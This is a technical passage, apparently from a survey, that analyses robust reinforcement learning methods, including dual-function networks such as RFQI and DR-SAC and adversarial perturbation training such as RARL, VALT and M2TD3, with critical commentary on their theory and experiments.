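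On the coin game, the learned policies matched the exact robust solution in every state at all three radii tested. The non-robust policy abstained from betting only at five heads. The robust policy abstained at three to seven heads when the radius was 0.5, and never bet when it was 2. On an inventory problem, the learned policies matched the exact solution at the two smaller radii, but 7% of decisions differed at the largest. The continuous test, a linear control problem, is weaker evidence because it falls outside the theory's assumptions and Hafsi and colleagues could compare the result only with the solution of a related problem. The two have the same general shape.

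With 5 grid points instead of 200 in the search for λ, the computed robust return fell from 0.155 to 0.103, but the greedy policy did not change. The computed return fell because every λ gives a lower bound on the robust return, as every η does for a KL ball, and the coarser grid found a looser bound.

Another experiment removed the term ∇V_{t+1} from the recursion. The resulting policies disagreed with the exact solution on about 63% of decisions in the coin game and 86% in the inventory problem. Hafsi and colleagues conclude that the robust-sensitivity term is necessary. However, removing it deletes the effect of every later decision. As the algorithm is written, only the parameters for the first step would then receive any gradient, and ordinary non-robust training would fail in the same way. (A random choice among three bets is wrong two-thirds of the time.)

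The paper handles ties with a separate exact algorithm for finite problems. It collects all the models that are nearly worst and uses a linear program to find a direction that improves the return under every one of them. The robust return never falls, and the limit points are policies that no small change can improve to first order, though they need not be globally optimal. The collection can become very large. If 20 state–action pairs each have two nearly worst distributions, it contains about a million models.

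### Nominal rollouts and worst-case visits

An exact inner solution gives the critic the right targets, but the gradient formula also requires states sampled from d*, and the simulator runs the nominal model. In the earlier example, the adversary raised the chance of a fall from 10% to 20.7%. Nominal rollouts therefore contain less than half as many falls as the formula requires, and the policy trains on too few of the states that follow a fall.

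In principle, importance weighting corrects this by weighting each rollout by the ratio of its worst-case probability to its nominal probability. Each fall multiplies the weight by 2.07, and each step without a fall multiplies it by 0.88. Over 100 steps, the mean squared weight is about 160,000, so it would take roughly that many nominal rollouts to provide as much information as one from the worst-case model.

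RAPO does not make this correction. Its training loop collects rollouts in the nominal environment, although Kim and Sreenath's abstract refers to "worst-case rollouts", and the dual parameter enters only through the critic's targets. The update therefore combines robust advantages with visits from the nominal environment, so it would not be the gradient of the robust return even with a perfect η at every pair.

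How much this matters depends on the policy network and on which states the rollouts reach. For an old policy π and a new one π′,

F(π′) − F(π) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · E[ A*_π(s, a) ]

where the states come from the worst-case visits of π′ and the actions from π′ itself. (Kim and Sreenath state this as an equality. In general it is only a lower bound, because the worst model for the new policy need not be the worst one for the old value function.) If the new policy's average robust advantage is non-negative in every state, the robust return cannot fall, however often each state occurs. The weighting matters when a network of limited size has to give up performance in some states to gain it in others. A more basic problem arises if nominal rollouts never reach a state, because then there is no data from which to improve the policy there.

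Two of the methods above avoid the mismatch. Wang and Zou restart nominal rollouts from the worst state, which is exact for R-contamination but requires finding that state and resetting the simulator to it. Hafsi and colleagues carry the gradient backwards through the moved states y*(x′), so they need only nominal samples, but they also need the very large second network.

Kim and Sreenath also cite RNAC, a robust natural actor-critic method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023, when they discuss simulators that can only run the nominal model. (Natural gradient methods measure a policy step by how much it changes the action probabilities, rather than how much it changes the parameters.) They group RNAC with methods that search over sampled models. If the sampled models are complete simulators, the policy can run in the worst of them, and the visits then match the values. The match holds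 only for that model, which may not be the true worst case.

A simulator that can restore a saved state allows a more direct solution. At each step, the algorithm draws m next states, samples one of them according to the tilted probabilities that RAPO already computes for its critic targets, and continues the rollout from there. The rollout would then follow the worst-case model, up to the sampling error from a finite m, but each step it keeps requires m simulator steps.

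## Learning one dual function for all states and actions

The exact solvers search for the dual parameter separately at each state–action pair. A network can replace these searches if it is trained on a single loss whose optimum gives the correct parameter for every pair. By the interchange theorem, the dual objective averaged over the training data is such a loss.

### Exchanging the average and the maximum

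Let D(s, a, β) be the dual objective at one pair, and μ the distribution of pairs in the data. A dual function g assigns a value of β to every pair. The theorem states that

E_μ[ sup over β of D(s, a, β) ] = sup over g of E_μ[ D(s, a, g(s, a)) ]

Computing the left side takes a separate search over β for each state-action pair, while computing the right side takes a single search over functions. The right side cannot be larger, because no function gives a higher value at any pair than the best β there. It is also not smaller, because choosing the best β at every pair defines a function that attains the left side.

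This function is a valid candidate if D is measurable in the pair and continuous in β, and the set of candidate functions is decomposable. Decomposable means that replacing any member's values on some region with other bounded, measurable values gives another member. The theorem comes from Rockafellar and Wets's textbook *Variational Analysis*. Panaganti and colleagues rely on it, as do Cui and colleagues. By the same theorem, if the optimum is finite, a function is optimal exactly when it gives an optimal β at almost every pair under μ.

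Neural networks do not form a decomposable set, because changing the weights to correct the output at one pair also changes it at others. The right side can then be smaller than the left, and the difference is the average amortisation gap. An extreme case is a network that can only output one number for all pairs. In the earlier walking example, with ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of next-state values was 0.1 in mid-stride and 20 at a bad landing. If the values are normally distributed, the optimal values of β are 0.22 and 44.7. If each case makes up half the data, the best shared value is 31.6. The landing's worst-case value is then only 0.5 too low, but the mid-stride value is 3.1 too low, which is 31 times the mid-stride standard deviation.

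If bad landings make up only 1% of the data, the best shared β drops to 4.5, which puts the worst-case value at a landing 45 below the mean instead of 8.9. The frequency of a pair does not matter with unrestricted functions, as long as it is above zero, but it helps determine which pairs get an accurate β when the network is limited. The situations that matter most for robustness, such as falls, are often rare. Real networks are far more flexible than this one, but they face the same trade-off wherever the right β changes abruptly.

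At pairs outside the data, g can take any value without affecting the loss. This does no direct harm in RFQI or DR-SAC, because both use g only at recorded pairs. The harm comes instead from the critic, whose targets depend on its own values for actions that the dataset may not contain.

### RFQI: alternating between two regressions

RFQI stands for robust fitted Q-iteration. Its critic is a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the highest Q-value in that state. The algorithm has N recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′) from the nominal model and no simulator. It uses the total variation set and fail state described earlier, so the dual function g outputs a threshold on the value scale. Starting from Q₀ = 0, it repeats two steps:

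1. Hold Q_k fixed and find the g_k that minimises the average of max(g(s, a) − V_k(s′), 0) − (1 − ρ) g(s, a).
2. Hold g_k fixed and fit Q_{k+1} by least squares to the targets r + γ [ (1 − ρ) g_k(s, a) − max(g_k(s, a) − V_k(s′), 0) ].

The dual step has to come first in each round because the right thresholds depend on the current values. The final policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

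Panaganti and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy's robust return is from the best possible. Besides the fail state, the proof needs three assumptions:

- No policy, run in the nominal model, visits any pair more than √C times as often as the data does.
- Applying the robust Bellman equation to any Q-function in the critic's class gives a function that the class can match, up to a mean squared error of e_Q.
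- For every Q-function in that class, the best available g comes within e_g of the unrestricted optimum of the dual loss.

After K rounds, with high probability, the gap is at most

γᴷ/(1 − γ)² + √C (√(6e_Q) + γe_g)/(1 − γ)² + 16/(ρ(1 − γ)³) · √(18CL/N)

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of functions in the two classes. The constant C turns an error averaged over the data into an error along a policy's own path, and it is infinite if some policy can reach a pair that the data never includes. The bound is far too loose to predict performance. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.5 and a million transitions, the last term exceeds 100,000 even for the smallest possible classes, while no return can exceed 100. The middle term shows how sensitive the bound is to the dual network: at the same γ, an e_g of only 0.01 adds at least 99.

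*Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar, 2024) introduces HyTQ, which weakens the coverage assumption. HyTQ combines a dataset with fresh interaction in the nominal environment, so the dataset only has to cover the state-action pairs that the best robust policy visits in that environment. It also replaces RFQI's limit on the adversary's divergence with a penalty that has a fixed weight.

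Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on a cart balancing a pole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 20 runs of each. On the cart, RFQI handled altered forces and random actions better than two non-robust methods. It did about as well as a "soft-robust" method, even though that method had trained online on several models from the uncertainty set and RFQI had seen data from only one. On Hopper, RFQI's reward held up at first as the leg joint's stiffness moved away from its training value, then declined more slowly than the non-robust methods' rewards.

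### What one recorded next state can teach

In a dataset with continuous states and actions, the same pair almost never occurs twice, so each pair has a single recorded next state s′. With that one sample in place of the expectation, the KL dual becomes

−β log exp(−V(s′)/β) − βε = V(s′) − βε

The logarithm cancels the exponential, and the remaining expression is largest at β = 0, where it equals V(s′), the ordinary non-robust target. Over the dataset, the objective is the average of V(s′) minus ε times the average of g, so the network that maximises it outputs zero everywhere. More data or a smaller network would not change this, and the algorithm would be running ordinary training while appearing to solve a robust problem.

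The failure comes from taking the logarithm of each sample separately, when the dual needs the logarithm of their average. A reliable estimate requires several next states from the same state-action pair, which Cui and colleagues call a double-sampling issue.

The total variation loss avoids this problem because it is linear in the expectation. In the earlier coin example, V is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the data contains many similar state-action pairs, with one flip each, and g assigns them all the same threshold t, then with ρ = 0.1 the average loss for t between 0 and 1 is 0.5t − 0.9t = −0.4t. The loss is lowest at t = 1, which matches the exact solution found earlier and gives the same robust value of 0.4.

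This works only if similar pairs share a threshold. A network flexible enough to memorise the dataset would set t = V(s′) for each record, and the target would become r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′), which is the target of ordinary training with a smaller discount factor. R-contamination sets have the same weakness. For the coin, the average worst-case value would be 0.45, which is too optimistic. An exact solver applied to each record separately would give the same answer. The network's limited flexibility is therefore useful in RFQI, because it pools evidence from similar pairs as well as saving computation.

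Cui and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear KL dual, but the KL dual can also be written in a linear form. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, keep a second dual variable ν, which the usual derivation eliminates. For a KL ball, the worst-case expectation is then

sup over β > 0 and ν of { ν − βε − β E[ exp((ν − V)/β − 1) ] }

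(The sign of ν differs between two of their equations, and this version agrees with the usual dual.) At the best ν, the expression reduces to the usual one-variable dual. No logarithm surrounds the expectation, so a single next state gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed β and ν. A network with two outputs could therefore learn from single records by pooling them, as RFQI does. But the estimates can be very noisy. At β = 0.1, the exponential for an outcome one unit below ν is about 8,100.

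Panaganti and colleagues' 2024 paper uses a similar form in RPQ, an offline companion to HyTQ. Like HyTQ, RPQ fixes the weight on the divergence penalty and learns only the remaining variable, which keeps the loss linear.

### DR-SAC: generating the missing next states

DR-SAC keeps the one-variable KL dual and generates extra next states with a variational autoencoder trained on the dataset. The encoder compresses each recorded next state, together with its state and action, into a short latent vector, and the decoder reconstructs the next state from that vector, the state and the action. To generate m next states for the same state-action pair, the algorithm feeds the decoder that pair with m random latent vectors. The average over these next states replaces the expectation in the dual.

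SAC, the underlying method, adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the policy random. DR-SAC repeats the following loop on batches of recorded pairs:

1. Update the autoencoder and generate m next states for each pair.
2. Take gradient steps on the network g(s, a), which outputs β, to raise the average KL dual.
3. Update the V-network towards the policy's average Q-value plus the randomness bonus.
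4. Update several Q-networks towards r plus γ times the KL dual, with β = g(s, a).
5. Update the policy to favour actions with high Q-values, again including the bonus.

Steps 3 and 5 use the lowest of the Q-networks' estimates to limit overestimation. Every pair now has m next states, so the dual at each pair has its own meaningful optimum, and g no longer has to pool records to find it. Cui and colleagues prove that an exact version of the loop converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite, but the proof does not cover the neural version.

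Using generated states introduces both the finite-sample optimism described earlier and the autoencoder's errors. Cui and colleagues bound the effect of the autoencoder's errors, assuming that the true and learned distributions have the same possible outcomes and a KL divergence of at most e². The error in one Bellman update is then at most proportional to e · exp(V_max/β₀), where V_max is the largest possible value and β₀ is at most 1/2. With V_max = 100, the exponential is at least exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, so the bound is useless in practice.

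A more basic difficulty is that in most of the test tasks, including the pendulum, the current state and action determine the next state. A perfect autoencoder would generate m identical next states, the best β would be zero, and DR-SAC would become ordinary SAC. Any robustness the KL ball provides in these tasks must therefore come from spread that the autoencoder adds by mistake. The strength of the adversary at a given ε depends on the size of that spread, so a more accurate model could produce a less robust policy.

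Cui and colleagues describe DR-SAC as largely insensitive to the choice of autoencoder. On the pendulum, they tried latent vectors of length 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and claim an advantage over SAC for lengths from 5 to 20. A normalising flow, another type of generative model, gave unstable results even on the unmodified pendulum. Diffusion models matched the autoencoder's robustness there but took at least 4.5 times as long to train.

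In the main experiments, Cui and colleagues trained each method on data from a trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. They then changed the environment and averaged the reward over 50 episodes.

| Task | Change at test time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | DR-SAC 35% better than SAC |
| Cart and pole | Sensor noise of 0.2 or 0.3 | DR-SAC over 75% better than SAC |
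| Lunar lander | Engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC at 240, all others below 180 |
| HalfCheetah | Rear joint damping changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC above 6,300, SAC falling below 5,950 |

The paper's headline figure, a reward 9.8 times that of SAC, comes from the lander with 30% less engine power. Lander rewards can be negative, so a ratio this large mostly reflects a SAC score close to zero. The gain on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot and the most complex of the tasks, is about 6%. Cui and colleagues also chose the radius for each task based on robustness in testing, an adjustment that SAC does not have.

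The comparison with RFQI is weaker still. DR-SAC beat RFQI on the cart, but RFQI used a total variation radius of ρ = 0.75 because that had been the best KL radius for DR-SAC, and the two radii aren't comparable. A total variation radius of 0.75 lets the adversary send the cart to the fail state with probability 0.75 at every step, so with γ = 0.99 the agent plans only about 1.3 steps ahead. RFQI still balanced the pole perfectly in the unmodified task, but a smaller radius might have made it more robust. On the pendulum and HalfCheetah, RFQI failed even in the unmodified tasks. Cui and colleagues suggest it failed because its implementation stays close to the actions in the dataset, many of which were random.

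### Using β to set the radius

A learned β can also control how quickly training becomes harder. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) starts with a small KL radius ε and increases it during training. Its method, DR-SPCRL, trains a network to output β(s, a), uses it in the critic's targets as DR-SAC does, and adjusts ε based on the network's average output.

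The reason for using β is that it measures the marginal cost of robustness. By the envelope theorem, a small increase in ε changes the optimal dual value at the same rate as if β stayed fixed, and with β fixed the term −βε has slope −β. For the coin at ε = 0.1, β is about 1.06, so raising ε to 0.11 should lower the robust value by about 0.01, and the exact value does fall from 0.280 to 0.270. Over a whole run, the costs at later steps add up:

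dV/dε = −γ/(1 − γ) · E[ β*(s, a) ]

where the average is over the worst-case visits. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 99.

DR-SPCRL balances this cost against a penalty for being far from the target radius. After each policy update it sets

ε ← ε − κ [ γ/(1 − γ) · β̄ + 2c(ε − ε_target) ]

where β̄ is the network's average output over a batch, κ is a step size and c controls the pace. The result is clipped to lie between 0 and ε_target. The radius settles below the target by γ/(1 − γ) · β̄/(2c), so overestimating β by 10% makes this shortfall 10% larger, and the final policy trains against a weaker adversary than intended. Underestimating β makes the radius grow too quickly. Random errors at individual pairs mostly cancel in the average, but systematic ones do not. One systematic error is built in: the batch comes from nominal rollouts, which contain fewer near-falls than the worst-case visits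 in the formula. Because β tends to be large near a fall, the average will usually be too low.

β is roughly σ/√(2ε), so it mainly reflects σ, the spread of next-state values. Satheesh and colleagues treat β as a sign of how much the agent is struggling, but an agent that has learned nothing may assign similar values to every state, and its β would then be as low as that of an agent that has mastered the task.

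An exact β would also prevent the radius from growing if it started too close to zero. As ε approaches zero, σ/√(2ε) grows without limit, and so does the pressure to keep the radius small. Suppose σ = 0.1 at every pair, γ = 0.99, c = 100 and the target is 1. With small steps, a radius that starts above about 0.0012 rises to about 0.96, while one that starts lower falls to zero and stays there. In the paper's experiments, the radius rose smoothly from about zero, which should not happen if the values vary and the network outputs the exact β.

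A likely explanation is that in all four test tasks, which simulate robots, the current state and action effectively determine the next state. The exact β is therefore zero for every state-action pair, and an accurate network would make ε follow a fixed curve towards the target regardless of what the agent had learned. The paper does not explain how it estimates the expectation over next states, but its algorithm samples stored transitions with one next state each, which would also drive β to zero.

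The dual term did affect training, however. On Hopper with 10% random actions, PPO with the full radius from the start scored 353, compared with 790 for ordinary PPO, possibly because β had not yet reached zero. Until it does, the target V(s′) − βε contains a penalty that varies between state-action pairs and does not correspond to any worst-case distribution.

Satheesh and colleagues tested DR-SPCRL with the algorithms PPO, SAC and DDPG on four robots under 15 test conditions, with five training runs each. The conditions covered random actions, sensor noise and altered physical parameters. DR-SPCRL was among the best two of seven methods in 154 of the 180 combinations. With PPO on HalfCheetah, under the largest change in physical parameters, it scored 935, compared with 386 for ordinary PPO. But it did not always improve the score. With SAC on Walker2d, under the strongest sensor noise,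 it scored 108, compared with 151 for ordinary SAC.

The paper reports an average gain of 24.1%, which the abstract describes as a gain over fixed or heuristic schedules and the results section describes as a gain over the second-strongest method. Some returns are negative or close to zero, so an average percentage depends heavily on how it is calculated. The results support the schedule as a practical technique, but they are weak evidence that the learned β measures the robustness penalty, since the exact penalty in these tasks is zero.

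### Learning values and dual functions online

RFQI's guarantee depends on a dataset that covers whatever any policy might do. Ghosh and colleagues drop the dataset. Their algorithm, RFL-φ, learns only from its own episodes of H steps in the nominal environment, with rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps a set of value functions that are consistent with the data so far, and each episode has four steps:

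1. Choose the value function in the set that predicts the highest return from the starting state.
2. Run the policy that is greedy for that function, and store the transitions.
3. For each candidate value function, fit a dual function by minimising the average dual loss on the stored data.
4. Use these dual functions to compute robust targets, and discard value functions that fit their targets much worse than the best alternative.

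Choosing the most optimistic candidate makes the algorithm explore. If the candidate's prediction is right, the policy is good; otherwise, the new data helps rule the candidate out. The dual functions therefore influence which data the algorithm collects, whereas RFQI uses data fixed in advance.

The guarantee again assumes that the value class can represent the result of every robust Bellman update, this time exactly. The dual class must come within e_g of the optimum for every candidate value function and under every policy's visitation distribution, whereas RFQI requires this only under a single data distribution. The dual loss for a single transition must stay below a bound B. The adversary may also only use next states that the nominal model can produce. Without this condition, the states that determine the worst case might never appear in training, and learning could take exponentially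 many samples.

Ghosh and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in robust value over K episodes compared with the best robust policy. Up to logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

√(dH²B²K) + e_g

Here d is the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which roughly counts how many times a new policy can expose a kind of error in the value functions that earlier policies did not expose. The bound has no coverage constant and does not depend directly on the number of states. If e_g is zero, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. A nonzero e_g means an error in every target, which would normally increase the shortfall in every episode, so it is surprising that e_g appears only once in the bound and is not multiplied by K.

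For total variation, the result implies that about H⁵ · min(H, 1/ρ)² · d/δ² steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy within δ of the best. The formula for KL is proportional to the square of the radius, so it cannot hold for small radii: it would fall to zero as the problem approached ordinary reinforcement learning, which still needs data. The algorithm is also impractical with neural networks as it stands, because it would have to keep track of every network that fits the data and train a separate dual function for each.

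## Networks that output the perturbation itself

The dual networks described so far output one or two numbers, which a formula turns into a worst case. No formula gives the worst push or the worst false sensor reading, so a primal adversary has to learn them from how they affect the robot's return.

### Why the exact inner problem is so expensive

Much of that effect comes late. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright. With γ = 0.99, its return is 100 if it never falls. A push that makes it fall 30 steps later leaves the immediate reward unchanged but lowers the return by about 74. The best push now also depends on the pushes that will follow. If the policy is fixed, choosing the pushes is itself a Markov decision process, in which the disturbance is the action, the reward is the negative of the robot's, and the policy is part of the environment.

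An exact inner loop would have to solve this second reinforcement-learning problem before every policy update. If training an adversary took 500 iterations, a run with 500 policy updates would need 250,000 adversary iterations. By comparison, the KL dual needs about twenty bisection steps per state–action pair.

The KL problem takes so little compute only because the critic's value function V already accounts for the later consequences of each next state, which leaves a one-step problem. Several of the methods below use a critic in the same way for perturbations. The remaining one-step problem is still harder than the KL dual, because the search runs over a vector and through neural networks, where a gradient method can stop at a local minimum. A disturbance that lasts a whole episode, such as a changed mass, does not split into one-step problems.

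### Forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced RARL, which builds on the idea from control theory that a modelling error acts like an extra force. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, extra drag acts on the robot's feet. A policy that withstands every force up to some limit should therefore withstand many errors in the simulator.

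The adversary network receives the same state as the policy and outputs forces on points the engineer chose. On Walker2d it outputs four numbers, a two-dimensional force on each foot. On HalfCheetah it outputs six, for the torso and both feet. The only limit on these forces is a maximum magnitude. The policy trains for some iterations against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against the fixed policy with the reward reversed, and the cycle repeats. Both use TRPO, a policy gradient method that limits the size of each update.

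Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task. In the unmodified simulator, the best RARL policies scored 5,854 on Walker2d and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,418 and 5,093 for the best policies from ordinary TRPO. The two methods scored almost the same on Hopper and a swimming robot. RARL policies also kept more of their reward when the torso's mass or the floor's friction changed, although the adversary had never altered either. The adversary learned forces that made physical sense, such as pushing a tilted pendulum pole further over and lifting Hopper's foot during ground contact to reduce its grip.

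The force limit is the weak point of this approach. Pinto and colleagues liken it to a percentile, because a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse outcomes, but they give no formula linking the two. An adversary that is too strong can make the task impossible. Later work still sets the limit by hand for each task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) uses smaller forces on sensitive systems such as Acrobot, a two-link swinging arm, because larger ones make the policy collapse. *UACER* (2025) caps the force in each environment for the same reason. Much of the recent work on force adversaries aims to make training steadier. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), the policy's return rose steadily on four tasks while the adversary grew stronger, whereas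 the returns of competing methods often fluctuated.

### Observations

An observation adversary alters the policy's observations without changing the robot or its surroundings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a network that takes the true state s and outputs a vector Δ. The algorithm projects s + Δ back into a small allowed set around s, usually a ball of radius ε, and the policy acts on the result. The next state still depends on the true s and the action taken, so the adversary can only make the robot take actions that its policy would take in a slightly different state.

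Perturbing only the agent's observations can make a policy fail badly. In a grid-world example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy is an exact table rather than a neural network, yet an adversary that can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position repeatedly steers the agent into a trap. On HalfCheetah and Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the strongest earlier attack made the robots nearly stop, while the learned adversary made them run backwards, which produced large negative rewards.

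ATLA trains the policy and the adversary in turn, holding the other fixed, as RARL does. The adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process, but the policy has a harder problem because it never sees the true state. Since remembering earlier observations can help the policy, Zhang and colleagues also used a policy network with memory and found it more robust.

Alternating training is expensive, since the steps that train the adversary do not train the policy. It also fits badly with off-policy methods such as SAC, which reuse old data. The adversary needs data from the current policy, and that policy keeps changing. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid both problems with a method called VALT. For a fixed policy, the adversary's value for showing a false observation s̃ in state s is

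Q_adv(s, s̃) = −E[ Q(s, a) ], with a drawn from π(· | s̃)

If the policy's critic estimates returns under attack, the adversary can be trained using that critic, without a critic or environment steps of its own.

VALT also replaces the hard worst case with a penalty α on the adversary's divergence from uniform noise within the allowed range. If the divergence is KL, the best adversary is

ν(s̃ | s) ∝ p(s̃ | s) exp(−V(s, s̃)/α)

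where p is the uniform noise and V(s, s̃) is the value of acting on s̃ in state s, including SAC's randomness bonus. This is exponential tilting again, applied to false observations instead of next states. One α serves every state, whereas RAPO's network outputs a separate η for each pair. Because p is zero outside the range, the limit ε still holds. The formula gives only relative probabilities, and sampling from them over 17 or 111 sensor readings is hard, so a variant called VALT-SOFT trains a network to match the distribution. Another, VALT-EPS, searches for the worst observation by gradient descent for each sample and mixes the result with uniform noise.

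Nakanishi and colleagues tested each policy against eight attacks, four of them learned. The table gives each policy's lowest score across the attacks. "Regularised SAC" has no adversary but penalises the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its input.

| Task | ATLA | SAC | Regularised SAC | VALT-SOFT | VALT-EPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 3,504 | −51 | 2,026 | 3,584 | 4,647 |
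| Hopper | 1,806 | 2,979 | 2,947 | 2,986 | 3,212 |
| Walker2d | 2,359 | 337 | 5,180 | 4,981 | 3,442 |
| Ant | 2,408 | −1,953 | 68 | 2,757 | 1,487 |

ATLA used 10 million environment steps on the first three tasks and 20 million on Ant. The SAC-based methods in the table used between 0.5 and 3 million. VALT's clearest gains are on HalfCheetah and Ant. On Hopper, plain SAC was already about as robust, and on Walker2d the regulariser alone did better than either version of VALT. VALT also scored much lower than plain SAC on HalfCheetah when there was no attack, about 6,000 compared with 10,985.

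Nakanishi and colleagues also tested the obvious alternative of training a SAC policy and a PPO adversary in turns. This needed 5 million more steps than plain SAC on three tasks and 10 million more on Ant, and its worst-case score was below VALT-SOFT's on every task except Hopper. They suggest that the two learners are hard to balance when trained this way.

### Actions

An action adversary adds a vector δ to the policy's motor commands. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, limit each entry of δ to ε, which they set between 0.1 and 0.3 for commands that run from −1 to 1. They decided against an adversary network because, they argue, finding the best adversary means solving another Markov decision process, which needs extra samples and can be harder than the original task.

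Their method trains a second critic, Q_adv, alongside the ordinary one. For a deterministic policy, its target is

r + γ · min over |δ| ≤ ε of Q_adv(s′, π(s′) + δ)

This is a robust Bellman equation with the disturbance in the action. Nie and colleagues prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the policy's value under the strongest possible adversary. Because Q_adv accounts for later attacks, the algorithm only has to find the worst δ for one step. It uses projected gradient descent, taking 15 to 20 small gradient steps per sample and clipping δ to keep it in range. (The printed update adds the gradient, but it should subtract it to minimise the value.) The policy then trains on a roughly equal mixture of the two critics, so it does not maximise the worst-case value alone.

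They applied the idea to PPO and to TD3, an off-policy method with a deterministic policy. On Walker2d, under the strongest of their attacks, the PPO version scored 1,936, compared with 1,319 for ordinary PPO, and the TD3 version scored 1,172, compared with 740 for ordinary TD3. They also compared the TD3 version with an earlier pair of methods that do train an action adversary alongside the policy, and reported the better of the two for each test. Under the strongest attack on Walker2d, the policy trained with an adversary scored 1,070, almost as high as the TD3 version. Without an attack, however, it scored only 2,616, compared with 4,725 for the TD3 version. On HalfCheetah, the corresponding scores were 1,461 and 12,088. The strongest attack in these tests minimises a critic of the same type as Q_adv, and the main comparison includes no attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so the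 true worst-case scores may be lower.

The new method needs fewer samples but more computation. On Walker2d, the TD3 version took 5.41 hours, compared with 1.87 hours for ordinary TD3 over the same number of steps. Nie and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the gradient search. The TD3 version matched ordinary TD3's attack-free performance after about half the steps, which took 2.70 hours.

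The objection about samples applies to training an adversary by reinforcement learning, not to amortisation in general. VALT-SOFT shows that a network can learn its perturbations from the policy's critic without additional interaction. The same approach should work here. A network g(s) trained to lower Q_adv(s, π(s) + g(s)) would replace the 15 to 20 gradient steps with one forward pass. Its perturbations might be less accurate than those found by the search, but it would need no additional samples.

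### Physical parameters

The adversary in M2TD3 chooses the simulator's parameters ω, such as the mass of a pole. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the true parameters lie in known ranges and stay fixed for an episode. This is the non-rectangular case, illustrated by the robot with an uncertain mass.

The adversary here is just one to three trainable numbers with no input, because the worst ω is not allowed to depend on the state. The amortisation happens in the critic, Q(s, a, ω), which takes the simulator parameters ω as an extra input and so predicts the return for any simulator in the range. At each update, the algorithm changes the policy to raise the average of Q(s, π(s), ω) over a batch of stored states, and changes ω to lower it.

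A single ω can get stuck. If a robot fails with both very light and very heavy bodies, gradient steps that start from a light body may never reach the heavy one. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidates. It trains the policy against whichever is currently worst and updates only that one. It replaces a candidate with a random draw from the allowed range if that candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. Episodes use random parameters at first and values near the candidates later, so the critic first learns about the whole range and then concentrates on the harmful part.

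Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3 on 19 tasks. For each task, they evaluated the policy at ten evenly spaced values per parameter and recorded the lowest average reward. M2TD3 beat domain randomisation, which trains on random parameters, on 13 tasks. It scored 822 against 318 on an inverted pendulum with uncertain pole mass, and 2,830 against 2,190 on one Walker2d task. It lost on both tasks with deliberately narrow parameter ranges, scoring 5,270 against 6,760 on HalfCheetah. When every parameter value is about equally difficult, training on the average already gives a good worst case, and the less stable max–min training only hurts performance.

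On the pendulum, the worst-case score rose from 577 with one candidate to 822 with five and 907 with ten, so a single learned adversary missed harmful parameters. M3DDPG's critic assumes that the adversary can pick a new ω at every step, which is close to the rectangular assumption and too pessimistic for a fixed mass. M3DDPG scored 109 on the pendulum, while a version of M2TD3 built on the same base algorithm scored 649 and also did better in most of the other tasks. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the difference to M3DDPG's unnecessarily strong adversary.

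### Transition models

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) makes the environment model itself the adversary. Like RFQI and DR-SAC, it starts from a fixed dataset. It trains networks that map a state and action to a normal distribution over the next state and reward. The policy then trains in this learned model. The model may be wrong where data is sparse, and the policy may exploit errors that favour it.

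The remedy is to make the model pessimistic wherever the data allows. RAMBO trains it to minimise

λV − (average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

where V is the policy's value inside the model and λ is a small weight. The gradient of V with respect to the model's parameters φ has the same form as a policy gradient:

E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) ∇ log T_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

The bracketed term is positive when a simulated transition is better than expected, and a descent step makes such transitions less likely. The policy's critic supplies V and Q. The likelihood term keeps the model accurate at recorded pairs, but nothing limits how pessimistic it becomes elsewhere.

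In the underlying theory, the limit is a cap on the squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the dataset. With high probability, the policy's worst-case value over the models within this cap is a lower bound on its real value. The practical algorithm replaces the cap with a fixed λ and total variation with likelihood, so it no longer enforces the limit that this guarantee depends on.

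Across 12 standard locomotion datasets, RAMBO's normalised scores totalled 826.2, compared with 773.0 for the best competing method and 694.4 for RAMBO without adversarial updates. The comparison with the non-adversarial version is biased towards RAMBO, because Rigter and colleagues took the best of three settings, including λ = 0, for each dataset. When they chose the settings without looking at test performance, the total was 785.5, which still suggests that the adversary helped. On six maze-navigation datasets, RAMBO totalled 67.0, far below the 378.0 of the best method without a learned model. All these scores measure performance in the true environment, so they show that pessimism protects against thin data, but not whether the policy still works when the robot changes.

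### Primal and dual designs compared

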